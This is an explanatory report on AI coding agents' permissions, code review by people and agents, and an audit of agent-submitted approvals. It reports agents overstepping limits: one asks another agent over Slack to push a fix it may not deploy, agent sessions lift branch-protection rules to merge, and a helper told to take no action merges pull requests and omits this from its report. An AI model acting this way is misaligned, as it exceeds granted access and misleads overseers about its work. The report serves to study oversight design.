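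A separate job with write access then fetches the latest version of main, applies the patch to a new branch, pushes the branch and opens a pull request, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. If someone has meanwhile changed the same lines on main, the job applies the patch to the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. By default, each run can open one pull request, with up to 100 changed files and a patch of up to 1,024 kilobytes. The pull request is a draft unless the team has chosen otherwise, and the agent can't override that setting.

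The job also compares the patch with a list of protected files. The list includes the files that name a project's dependencies (the outside components it uses), the CODEOWNERS file, instruction files for agents, and everything in the .github folder, where workflows are kept. The agentic workflow's definition is in that folder, so the list also protects the agent's limits against changes by the agent.

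A team chooses what happens when a patch changes a protected file. The default policy, "blocked", refuses the request with an error. Under "fallback-to-issue", the job opens an issue with instructions that let a person apply or reject the changes. The "allowed" policy removes the restriction. If a workflow takes its policy from a variable and the value is misspelt, GitHub applies "blocked". A team can also list the only files the agent may change, and the job then rejects any patch that touches another file.

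These defaults leave most source code unprotected. If the agent edits an ordinary file and mistakenly makes the form send its data to an old address, the patch will probably reach a draft pull request. Narrower permissions wouldn't help, because an agent that can't edit the form can't fix it either. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce something that looks legitimate but is wrong for the context, and suggests monitoring and periodic review. A person or another agent still has to check the diff before the merge.

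Teams can also let an agent submit reviews, including approvals, through safe outputs, but GitHub recommends allowing only comments. When an agent opens a pull request through safe outputs, GitHub doesn't start the usual test workflows unless the team sets that up. This keeps the agent's code away from any secrets in those workflows, but the reviewer may have to read the diff without test results.

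### A dependency fix that also edits a build workflow

Suppose somebody finds a security flaw in the published component that the charity's form uses to check email addresses. The corrected version works only with a newer release of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript during the build. The agent updates package.json and package-lock.json, which specify the versions of the site's components. It then edits the workflow that builds and deploys the site so that it installs the newer Node.js.

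Both edits are reasonable, but an attacker would want the same combination. The new component's code may run during the build, and the workflow file determines which secrets the build can use. What happens next depends on the charity's settings:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Default ("blocked") | The job refuses the request, and the failure report names the protected files |
| "fallback-to-issue" | The job opens an issue, and a person decides whether to apply the patch |
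| Dependency files exempt, .github still blocked | The job refuses the request because the patch includes the workflow |
| Dependency files exempt, .github edits removed from the patch | The job opens a draft pull request with only the dependency update |
| "allowed", plus an app that may edit workflows | The job opens a draft pull request with both edits |

The last row needs extra setup because the token GitHub normally gives a workflow can't have permission to edit workflow files. The charity would have to register a GitHub App with that permission and turn on the relevant option. If it turned on the option without configuring the app, the workflow wouldn't compile.

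The fourth setting probably suits the charity best. The site's tests will fail until someone updates Node.js, but a staff member can make that one-line edit without judging the agent's version of it. The dependency update still deserves a review, since the new release of the component could be malicious. If the charity's agents do this kind of work every week, staff may get tired of finishing their changes by hand. They could then choose "fallback-to-issue", though they would be back to approving changes to the deployment workflow.

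### Access through another agent

Safe outputs limit what an agent can write directly, but the agent may be able to ask another agent to write something. Anthropic discovered this with an agent that responds to faults in its live services. Clinton explains that the agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and writes an incident report. It sometimes writes a code change too, but it isn't supposed to deploy it. Anthropic gave it permission to create documents, post in company channels and read production logs.

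After Anthropic upgraded the underlying model, the agent contacted another Claude agent over Slack on its own initiative. The second agent could write code, and the first asked it to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change.

Although the permission to post messages looked harmless, it let the agent get the second agent to do anything that agent would do on request. A team assessing an agent's scope therefore has to include every agent it can contact, directly or through other agents. If the charity's commenting agent can message its fixing agent, keeping "Contents" read-only for the commenting agent gives less protection than it appears to.

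Clinton recommends drawing the boundary "around access and actions, not around a model's instructions". The timing supports him, since the agent already had permission to post on Slack and nobody reported a problem until a new model used that permission differently. A team that relies on its agents' past behavior has to reassess them at every model upgrade.

The case also supports human approval, because a review gate caught what the permissions had let through. Anthropic still lets its agents contact one another. They now routinely exchange messages on Slack, which the company logs in its security monitoring system. Another precaution would be to let an agent act on another agent's request only if both have the necessary permission. GitHub already applies that rule to apps that act on behalf of users. Under this rule, the fixing agent would refuse to push code for the commenting agent.

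### Finding out what a task needs

Text in a repository can influence which permissions an agent requests, so a team needs an independent way to determine what a task requires. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that does this by taking permissions away. The program examines the files that tell agents how to work in a repository. First, a language model lists the permissions these instructions call for, such as reading a file, running a program or connecting to a server.

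Aletheia then runs the agent on a task with all of these permissions. It restores the project to its original state, removes one permission and runs the same task again with the same instructions. It counts the permission as unnecessary if the agent's code passes the tests both with the full set and without that permission, and if the removal reduced what the agent could do. The last condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder. Testing each permission in this way takes *n* + 1 runs for a file that calls for *n* permissions, and Aletheia flags the file if any of them is unnecessary.

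In the researchers' tests, Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and three of the 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

The perfect detection rate comes from an easy test. The researchers tested one model on one small task, renaming a function in a Python program. That task needs so little access that almost any further request would count as unnecessary. Proper instructions for publishing a release could therefore fail the test. Shi and colleagues say that a flag shows only that a file calls for more than the tested task needs.

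The method also doesn't find the smallest workable set of permissions. An agent with two editing tools may be able to work without either one, but it still needs one of them. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary either, since agents sometimes fail for other reasons. Still, the charity could adapt the idea to its own agents by running their ten most common tasks with each permission removed in turn, dropping the permissions that no task needed, and then checking that the tasks still work with what remains.

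Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, starts from the agent's role instead of the task. Each agent belongs to one of five tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Can change files | Can run system commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing | No | No |
| Scribe | Scanning and documentation | Only in declared folders | No |
| Operations | Version control, builds and deployment | Yes | Yes |
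| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating the work | Yes | Yes |

When a team installs an agent, an ordinary program checks its definition and refuses it if it lists a tool its tier forbids. Madatha argues that a language model can't do this job, because one unpredictable component can't be trusted to control another. In tests, the program accepted 237 valid definitions and refused all 15 that Madatha had written to exceed their tier's limits. This confirms that the program works as designed but doesn't measure its value to a team.

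The tiers constrain some agents much more than others. A documentation agent in the scribe tier can't run commands. The charity's fixing agent would be a specialist, and it could run commands that use any token it finds on the machine. Enforcement after installation also varies. Claude Code rejects tools that an agent's definition doesn't list, but Codex, Windsurf and some other coding tools do little or nothing to enforce such lists.

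Few teams have written down limits on what their agents may do. Madatha examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found declared permissions in 31, or 0.5%. About a third of the GitHub Actions workflows in the same sample declared permissions. Agent configuration formats vary so much that the search may have missed some declarations, and Madatha treats the 0.5% as only indicative.

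### Tasks that need broad or unforeseen permissions

A team can't list permissions in advance for a task it doesn't yet understand. Suppose the agent starts work on the email field and finds the fault in a component that the charity keeps in another repository. It can't access that repository, so it stops and asks. If this happens five times a day, whoever answers will probably issue a broad token to end the interruptions. Narrow permissions can bring back the frequent prompts that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of the time.

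Some tasks need broad access from the start. To build and test software, an agent may need compilers, scripts and much of what is installed on the machine. GitHub calls this a fundamental tradeoff between security and utility. As a compromise, its Agentic Workflows let the agent read most of the machine's files but change them only in selected places, and hide some folders completely. This works because these tasks need broad access mostly for reading and running files. An agent that had to change forty repositories would still need write access to all forty, through either one broad grant or forty separate ones.

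Supporters of narrow permissions reply that teams can grant permissions per task. The agent starts with few permissions, and when it finds the faulty component, it requests write access to only that component's repository for an hour. A person can decide without reading any code, because they only need to judge whether the task plausibly involves that repository. Approval covers every change the agent might push there during that hour, so the repository's own rules must still protect its main branch.

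Parkinson and colleagues propose automating most of these grants with a scheme called elastic least privilege. An agent has a small baseline of permanent permissions. Its owner sets an "envelope", which is the most the agent can obtain without a policy change, and the organisation sets a "ceiling" of combinations that it may never hold. A separate program issues each extra permission as a lease that expires. Holding extra permissions uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use and can return a permission early to save some of it.

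The cost per minute is *s* × *w*, plus a surcharge for repeated requests. The weight *w* is the sum of the weights of the extra permissions, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains.

In Parkinson and colleagues' example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send information outside. An agent that has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, must repair a failing build in a public repository. Its *f* is 1/3 and its *s* is 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access would let the agent send information outside, which would raise *s* to 3 and *w* to 4, so read and write access together would use 12 units a minute.

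If the agent requests read and write access at the start and keeps both for 20 minutes, it uses 240 units. If it reads for six minutes, then requests write access and returns both six minutes later, it uses 93, including the surcharge. The second plan also leaves write access open for six minutes instead of 20.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulated an agent that tries to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and loses access to each after 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish through a pull request, regardless of the agent's budget.

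Nobody has tried the scheme on real agents. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves open whether agents would respond to prices. It cites tests in which six of 11 models chose a tool with more permissions than they needed in over 30% of cases, so agents probably won't choose narrower permissions unless something prompts them to. The limits are supposed to hold even if an agent ignores the prices, but only if all its actions go through the issuing program. An agent could get around them by sending a Slack message to another agent that has separate credentials.

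The ceiling can also block legitimate work. An agent that has read public issues and private code can't publish anything for the rest of the session, even if its task is to move some of that code into a public repository. An owner would have to approve an exception.

The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, but time is a poor measure of harm when an agent can copy the charity's donor list in seconds. For access whose misuse nobody can undo, Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning it or requiring separate approval for each use. Under their scheme, the charity would still need a person's approval each time an agent opened the donor list.

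## Does human review catch what automated review misses?

Requiring a person's approval protects the donor list only if the person sometimes rejects changes that an automated check would have allowed. The three views differ on how often that happens. People who want human approval for every change expect reviewers to find a useful share of the defects that agents miss, even in small changes. Supporters of risk tiers expect human review to help a lot with risky changes and very little with the rest. Advocates of narrow permissions expect people and agents to miss enough of the same defects that harmful changes will get through whoever reviews them.

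Testing these predictions requires knowing which defects each reviewer catches, not just how many. Suppose an agent catches 80 of 100 defects and a person catches 40. If the person's 40 are all among the agent's 80, the person adds nothing. If they include the 20 that the agent missed, the pair catches all 100. If their mistakes are independent, the person finds eight of the 20, for a total of 88. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to count than this overlap, such as whether a person took part in a review or whether the change merged.

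### How often people review agents' changes

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced 2,860 public GitHub repositories that had both agent and human pull requests in 2025, with records up to February 2026. On average, 34.5% of a project's agent pull requests merged with no human review, compared with 30.5% of its human ones. The larger difference is in who did the reviewing:

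| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author took part in about a quarter of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones. This count treats the agent as a tool and the person who invoked it as the author. If the agent is considered the author, that person becomes an outside reviewer, and the share for agent pull requests rises to 65.5%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both counts defensible. The stricter first count seems more useful for catching defects, because a person who asked for the wrong thing is likely to approve it.

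Across all the merged agent pull requests in the sample, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human pull requests of about 14%. These figures give more weight to busy projects, while the 34.5% average counts every project equally and includes the early months. Among projects that merged some work unreviewed, agents' changes to tests skipped review 69% of the time and their bug fixes 25% of the time. Maintainers may already have been informally sorting changes by risk.

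More reviews don't necessarily mean more careful ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' work and commented less over time. Their own sample excludes private repositories and any review outside GitHub.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found much less review in an older dataset, AIDev. Of 33,596 agent pull requests in fairly popular repositories, 61.38% had no recorded review, agents alone reviewed about 23%, and people helped review about 16%. Much of this seems to be due to which projects the agents were working in. In repositories where the dataset also had human pull requests, people helped review 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

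About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests in those repositories were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. But Duma and colleagues had to count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so a maintainer who read the whole diff and approved it without commenting would be counted the same as one who never opened it.

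### Why a merge rate doesn't measure defects caught

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, used AIDev to compare outcomes under human and automated review. They started with 3,109 pull requests, but their main comparison covers only the 281 reviewed solely by agents and the 1,176 reviewed solely by people. Of the agent-reviewed pull requests, 45.20% were merged, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed by people. They conclude that reviewing agents should assist people, not replace them.

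The merge rates don't support that advice, though it may be good. Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests are defective. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 has a merge rate of 80%, and so does one who rejects 20 sound ones and approves every defect. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a merge rate of 100%. The lower rate under automated review could mean that the agents caught more defects or that they raised more false alarms.

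It could also have little to do with the agents' reviews. In this sample, reviewing agents left comments but never formally approved or rejected anything. If no person commented, perhaps no maintainer was interested in the change. About 20% of the pull requests with only automated review were still open, twice the share in the human group. The comparison also excludes pull requests that a person formally approved or sent back for changes, which are the clearest cases of human review.

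In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 agent pull requests from AIDev. Of the 353 rejected, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Of the 364 merged, 79.1% had no visible revision in response to feedback and no commit from a reviewer. Some reviewers may have checked the code and found nothing wrong, while others may have barely looked.

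Comment quality is only slightly more informative. Chowdhury and colleagues examined 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed, and in 60.2% of them, fewer than a third of the comments contained words associated with serious problems. They argue that these noisy comments contributed to the closures, but they didn't score the comments on merged pull requests, so they can't tell whether those were less noisy.

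Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, did include merged pull requests. They had a language model score 7,416 comments by reviewing bots on 4,532 agent pull requests. The average relevance was 6.91 out of 10, and it tended to fall as the bots commented more, though the correlation was weak (−0.2). Comment quality had almost no relation to whether a pull request merged. A team that wants people to read its agents' comments should probably have the agents write fewer. A relevant comment can still be wrong about the code, so these scores don't count defects either.

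### Revert rates by agent

Reverts are closer to what matters, since people usually revert a change because something went wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days:

| Author | Share reverted within 90 days | Difference from the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | Clearly lower |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | Within chance |
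| Cursor | 11.4% | Within chance |
| People | 11.5% | |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | Within chance |
| Devin | 14.5% | Clearly higher |

The differences between agents are larger than any general difference between agents and people. Kraishan cautions that the agents did not receive their tasks at random, so Codex may have had easier work. The estimate for Claude Code is also imprecise because it is based on only 267 pull requests.

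The 11.5% for people looks high compared with the 1.7% that Vercel gives as its usual rate. This may be partly due to Kraishan's method, which looked at the file each pull request had changed most and searched for later commits whose messages mentioned a revert. That search might count the reversal of a different change to the same file, though it also misses faulty code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert.

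The table compares who wrote the changes, but the disagreement about approval gates is about who reviews them. In Kraishan's figures, only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's, yet Copilot's changes were about twice as likely to be reverted. This is more plausibly because maintainers look harder at difficult changes, which also fail more often, than because review does harm. Separating the two effects would require choosing at random which changes get a human review.

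All five studies of AIDev use the same body of pull requests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate datasets would be. According to Kraishan, the agent activity in AIDev runs from December 2024 to July 2025, more than a year before researchers tested the Claude 5.5 models as reviewers in November 2026. Both the agents that write code and those that review it have improved since July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues used newer records, but these also predate the Claude 5.5 models.

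### Experiments with planted defects

When researchers plant defects, they know exactly which ones a reviewer missed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automated checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

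Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They handed over defective code in the other 43 cases, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a change is safe.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

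Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The fix rate also rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Teams that require human approval therefore have a reason to choose reviewers who know the code, give them enough time and tell them what they missed.

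The 39% shouldn't be treated as a general catch rate for human review. The participants were working with the agent on small functions, not reviewing a colleague's pull request. Their success also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

Models can do much better on planted defects, at least in some settings. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) compared eight models as reviewers of scientific code. The models caught between 31 and 46 of 47 defects (66% to 98%), but they also rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The three that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. A team could use one of those three for dangerous code, where a missed defect does more harm than a false alarm, and a more lenient model for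 its help pages.

The two experiments set different tasks, so their results don't show that models review twice as well as people. The people had to find and repair faults in everyday Python functions, while the models had to accept or reject changes to astrophysics software. No defect appeared in both experiments, so they can't show whether people and models catch the same defects. The models might have missed the ignored refunds, and an astrophysicist might have found the defects that the models missed.

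### Maintainers who accepted or refused an agent's code

In May 2026, an agent persuaded maintainers of Fedora, a version of Linux, to merge questionable code into its installer, Anaconda. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* reports that the agent also reassigned bugs, invented unhelpful replies to bug reports and sent pull requests to other projects, some of which accepted them. Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team, traced the activity through a contributor's account and wrote to its holder on 27 May. According to It's FOSS, the holder replied that his credentials had been compromised and he was not involved.

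The code appears to have reached a release. Tutorial of Life's *an ai agent submitted code to fedora* (2026), a blog post based partly on LWN's account, says that Anaconda 45.5 included it on 26 May and version 45.6 reverted it on 2 June. Fedora removed the account's group privileges, a remedy consistent with the case for narrow permissions. Williamson also asked contributors to label AI-generated explanations of bugs and fixes as possibly incorrect unless a human expert had carefully reviewed them. Such labels would help a maintainer decide how much to trust a persuasive explanation, provided that whoever controls the agent adds them.

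In August 2026, a human maintainer refused malicious code from an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

Human approval was the last gate in both cases, and it worked in one. Two incidents can't show how often it works, especially since news outlets seldom report it when a maintainer quietly closes a suspicious pull request. They also don't show whether an automated reviewer would have made the same decision.

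### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test this better by planting defects in real changes and randomly assigning each change to review by a person, an agent or both. *Plausible Is Not Enough* calls for controlled experiments on whether evidence such as human-validated tests affects approval decisions.

Researchers would start with agents' changes that have run without trouble for some time. They would sort these into risk tiers using a team's ordinary rules, then add a defect to some and leave the others alone. The unaltered changes are needed to measure false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every defect. The study would need many of them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), the test of the Claude 5.5 models, included only 35 correct patches, so its estimates of false alarms were very uncertain.

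In the group assigned to human review, an agent would review the same changes, but the person wouldn't see its verdict. Researchers could then count the defects that the agent missed and the person caught. They could also estimate *c*, the probability that a second reviewer approves a harmful change that the first has approved. In the group assigned to joint review, the person would see the agent's findings before deciding. The findings might point the person to the right line, or the person might stop looking after seeing a clean report. Comparing the groups would show which effect is stronger.

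A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted defect. In the astrophysics test, the main reviewing model rejected 46 defective changes but cited the planted defect as the reason for only 44. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) had 20 people check AI work containing eight planted defects and tied each catch to the participant's written words. Reviewers may also find real defects that nobody planted, so someone who doesn't know which group a review came from should examine its other objections.

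The experiment would need hundreds of different defects. Suppose 200 defective changes in one tier go to human review, the agent misses 40 of them, and people catch ten of those 40. The estimated share of the agent's misses that people catch is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. Having more people review the same few defects wouldn't solve this. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran AI review set-ups three times each on eight cases. One set-up found 22 of 24 defects and another found 14. The difference looked significant (*p* = 0.017), but *p* rose to 0.0625 when Kwon accounted for the repeated runs.

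A realistic experiment takes more reviewer time. If half the changes are defective, reviewers will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people. If only 2% of changes were defective, as in the earlier invented example, people would have to review 10,000 changes to see 200 defects. At 10%, they would review 2,000, which would take 500 hours per tier at 15 minutes each. Several companies could share that work by mixing the planted changes into their normal queues, with their reviewers' general consent and a block that stops any planted change from merging.

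Separate results for each tier would help evaluate each view. If people caught a good share of the defects that agents missed in every tier, that would support requiring human approval for every change, at least where the defects would cost more than the reviews. If people caught a good share only in the high-risk tier, teams could let agents approve changes in the other tiers. If severe defects still got past joint review, a team would need to limit what the affected code could do, however many approvals it required. The low-risk tier should therefore include some severe defects in changes that look harmless, such as a help page edit that sends donors to the wrong site.

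## Does an approval record show that a person decided?

In such an experiment, the researchers would know who reviewed each change. Researchers studying public repositories have to infer this from the platform's records, which identify only the account that submitted a review. A team that requires human approval relies on the same records to show that people followed the rule. If agents submit approvals through people's accounts, the records can show full compliance even when no person looked at a change.

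Adam Manji measured how often agents had submitted such approvals at Bashi AI, where he is the technical lead. The London startup's software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos. Prospective clients had asked how the company protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. CC8.1 doesn't require approval by a second person, but Bashi AI had chosen to offer that as its evidence of controlled changes. Manji's audit, *Who Approved This*, covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026.

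### Agents working under people's names

Bashi AI's engineering team is Manji and two software engineers, all of whom use agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session, the orchestrator, tracked the work and carried out merges. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Others wrote code and sometimes started their own helpers for single steps.

None of these agents had its own GitHub identity. Manji's sessions used his login, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the branch protection rules. The engineers' agents used the engineers' logins.

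Manji links 657 of the 786 pull requests (84%) to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account, and he inferred that agents had opened nearly all of them. He could check 342 of the 428 against saved transcripts, and he confirmed that a session had opened 330 of those. A dependency bot opened another 63 pull requests. The remaining 66 had no marker and came from the engineers' accounts, but people didn't necessarily write them.

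### Matching transcripts to approvals

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the computer where it runs. Manji searched about 2,240 session files for commands that approved or merged a pull request, then matched each command to the event GitHub recorded afterwards. He allowed up to ten minutes between a direct command and its event, and up to four hours if the agent used a script that waits for tests.

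He then checked small samples of the matches by hand, 15 approvals and 15 merges. All the approval matches were correct, as were 14 of the merge matches. In the one error, he had matched the merge to an agent's earlier, interrupted command instead of the later agent command that performed it, so he was still right that an agent had acted.

Between 28 September, when the team began working under its approval rule, and 16 October, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted every approval. His account also made 317 merges, and agents performed or arranged at least 310 of them. The surviving transcripts cover this whole period. They begin on 14 September because Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days.

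Manji had intended the process to work this way. The reviewing session examined an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the latest commit, and approved it through his account. GitHub then recorded an approval by the technical lead.

### What the 71 approvals do and don't show

From 3 October, the team kept branch protection on, and over the next two weeks it merged 263 pull requests into main, excluding the dependency bot's. All 263 had a passing required check and a valid approval from an account other than the author's. Of these, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account.

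In 57 of those 71 cases, the change also carried markers showing that the engineer had used an agent. One agent had helped make the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed two people.

Manji made some of the 71 approval decisions himself and had a session submit them. He left others to sessions he had told to review the code critically. He kept no record of which were which, so the number of merges he never decided on could be anywhere from zero to 71.

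Suppose the charity's director reads the fix to the sign-up form and tells her agent to approve it. The next day, she tells the agent to approve anything that looks sound. GitHub would record the approvals the same way, even though she decided to approve the form fix herself and left the later decisions to the agent.

Manji also couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals behind the other 192 merges, because he had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. His sessions had opened 185 of those pull requests, so the engineers were the main human check on his agents' work.

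GitHub's records identified the account that took each action, and the transcripts usually identified the session. Neither showed who decided to accept the change, and separation of duties depends on that decision.

### Testing the gate on three pull requests

Manji also checked whether each merge had the evidence that the team's rule required. Instead of assuming that GitHub had enforced the rule, he recalculated the result from its records:

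1. Find the head commit at the time of the merge.
2. Look for an approval of that exact commit, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. Ignore it if someone dismissed it or the same reviewer later gave a different verdict.
3. Find the latest run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge.
4. Pass the pull request only if the approval exists and the check finished successfully before the merge.

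Three pull requests from 14 October show how the test works. Agents had built a redesign of the site's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below. Only the lowest, #1337, would merge into main. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15, and the orchestrator then began merging them from the top down.

| Pull request | Merged into | Time of merge (UTC) | Approval of the head commit | Required check on the head commit | Result |
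|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1345 | Working branch | 17:16:47 | Yes, before the merge | Started at 16:21:21 and passed before the merge | Pass |
| #1344 | Working branch | 17:16:56 | No, only of an earlier commit | Started at 17:27:29, after the merge | Fail |
| #1337 | main | 18:06:44 | Yes, at 17:51:59 | Passed between 18:06:05 and 18:06:30 | Pass |

Nothing changed #1345 between its approval and its merge. Merging it added a commit to the branch behind #1344, so the version of #1344 that the engineer had approved was now out of date. The orchestrator merged #1344 nine seconds later. The check on the new version passed, but it started more than ten minutes after the merge, so it could not have justified merging.

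The same process changed #1337, but main was a protected branch, so GitHub dismissed the old approval. The engineer approved the combined change, the check passed, and the merge followed 14 seconds later.

The test catches approvals that name the wrong version and checks that finish too late. It can't detect whether a person made the decision, so all 71 merges that relied on agent-submitted approvals passed it.

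### Where the gate failed

Manji applied the test to every merge except the dependency bot's:

| Period | How the rule applied | Merges | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | The rule applied, but agents suspended it for some merges | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | The rule stayed on for main and production | 273 | 267 |

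During setup, the required check had passed before 379 of the 391 merges. The main gap was in approval, as 264 merges went ahead without approval from anyone other than the author, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier version.

**Suspended rules.** On 25 September, an agent session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it. That session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule about two hours later. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. From 30 September, during security work the team had logged as an emergency, scripts repeatedly lifted the rule for a single merge and then restored it.

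During the transition period, 17 merges into main or production lacked the required evidence. Thirteen received approval afterwards, and the other four never did. Manji describes these merges as deliberate exceptions, so the agents weren't necessarily acting against his wishes. Every rule change in the transcripts came from an agent session, but the transcripts wouldn't show changes a person made on GitHub's website.

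On 1 October, while enforcement was off, a merge script was the only remaining safeguard. After a re-run of a failed job, the script read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required check, wrongly treated the tests as passed, and merged four pull requests. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The team's change log listed all four as passing.

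The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. The script now reads the required check directly.

On 14 October, the orchestrator merged the seven upper pull requests of the redesign in 58 seconds. Six failed the test in the same way as #1344. GitHub didn't block the merges because branch protection covered only main and production. The team's policy allowed merges between working branches, and the combined change of 1,325 lines later went through the gate on main. But the history lists the technical lead as making all seven merges, six of them on approvals of outdated versions.

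In August, a helper agent told to research and report but take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, and the team found out from a routine query. After mistakes like this, Manji wrote standing corrections for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections from 21 September to 8 October, three were backed by a technical mechanism, seven were partly backed by one, and 35 were only instructions. A model helped classify them and nobody independently checked its work, so the split is approximate.

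The branch rules now stop agents from merging unapproved work into main. An agent that Manji has told not to merge anything can still merge an approved pull request, because his login allows it. Narrow permissions would have helped here, because an agent without administrative access couldn't have suspended the rule, whatever its instructions.

### What the engineers say they checked

On 18 October, Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed agents' work. One gave a 3 on a five-point scale to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and the other gave it a 4. The engineer who answered 3 usually reads a good part of the diff. Review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post.

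An approval from this engineer therefore means that a person examined the agents' findings and accepted the change, but not necessarily that anyone read all the code. The engineer could miss a fault that the review agents also missed.

Both engineers said their reviews helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values, and that reading the diff alone added little. One engineer ran a test five times, and it failed three times, although the automated check had passed.

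Dismissing an approval when the pull request changes keeps approvals tied to the right version, but the replacement approval may involve much less review than the original. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals for this reason. In 29 cases, the change only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff after such an update as "close to zero effort".

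A record can also misrepresent a decision a person did make. The same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that the team fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer could have blocked the merges by requesting changes, but a condition written in an approval had no effect on the gate.

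These answers come from only two people, and Manji manages both. He asked them to respond privately, but they may still have softened their criticism.

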